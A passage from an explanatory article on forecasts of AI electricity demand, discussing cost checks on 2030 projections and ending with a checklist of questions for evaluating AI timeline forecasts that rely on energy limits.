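Finally, many forecasts project demand without accounting for who would pay for it, so a large energy figure with no cost beside it is a warning sign. Kamiya and Coroamă checked the cost of forecasts that put AI at 700 to 900 TWh in 2030. They found that developers would have to spend more than $2 trillion on AI chips and run every chip ever made at full power, which Kamiya and Coroamă considered unrealistic. Spending on that scale has since become more plausible. The IEA expected the capital spending of the largest technology companies to rise by 75 percent in 2026 from more than $400 billion in 2025, which would bring the two-year total to over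 $1.1 trillion, though not all of it goes on chips. Mytton also points out that cheaper AI can increase total electricity use if its use grows enough.

### Questions for a forecast of AI dates

Kamiya and Coroamă suggest that non-experts distrust an energy study if they can't answer yes to most of a few basic questions about its data and methods. A forecast of AI dates that mentions energy calls for a slightly different set:

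- Would the milestone arrive before the power limit takes effect?
- Did anyone measure the starting figure for energy use, and in what year?
- How fast does efficiency improve, and does the forecast count the same gain again as algorithmic progress?
- What causes each growth rate, and when might that cause run out?
- How much of the expected power supply is running or under construction, and what share of the rest will be built?
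- Are the gigawatts a peak or an average, and do they include cooling?
- Who pays for the computing, and how much would they buy at twice the price or half of it?
- How far does the date move if the energy estimate is wrong by a factor of three in either direction?
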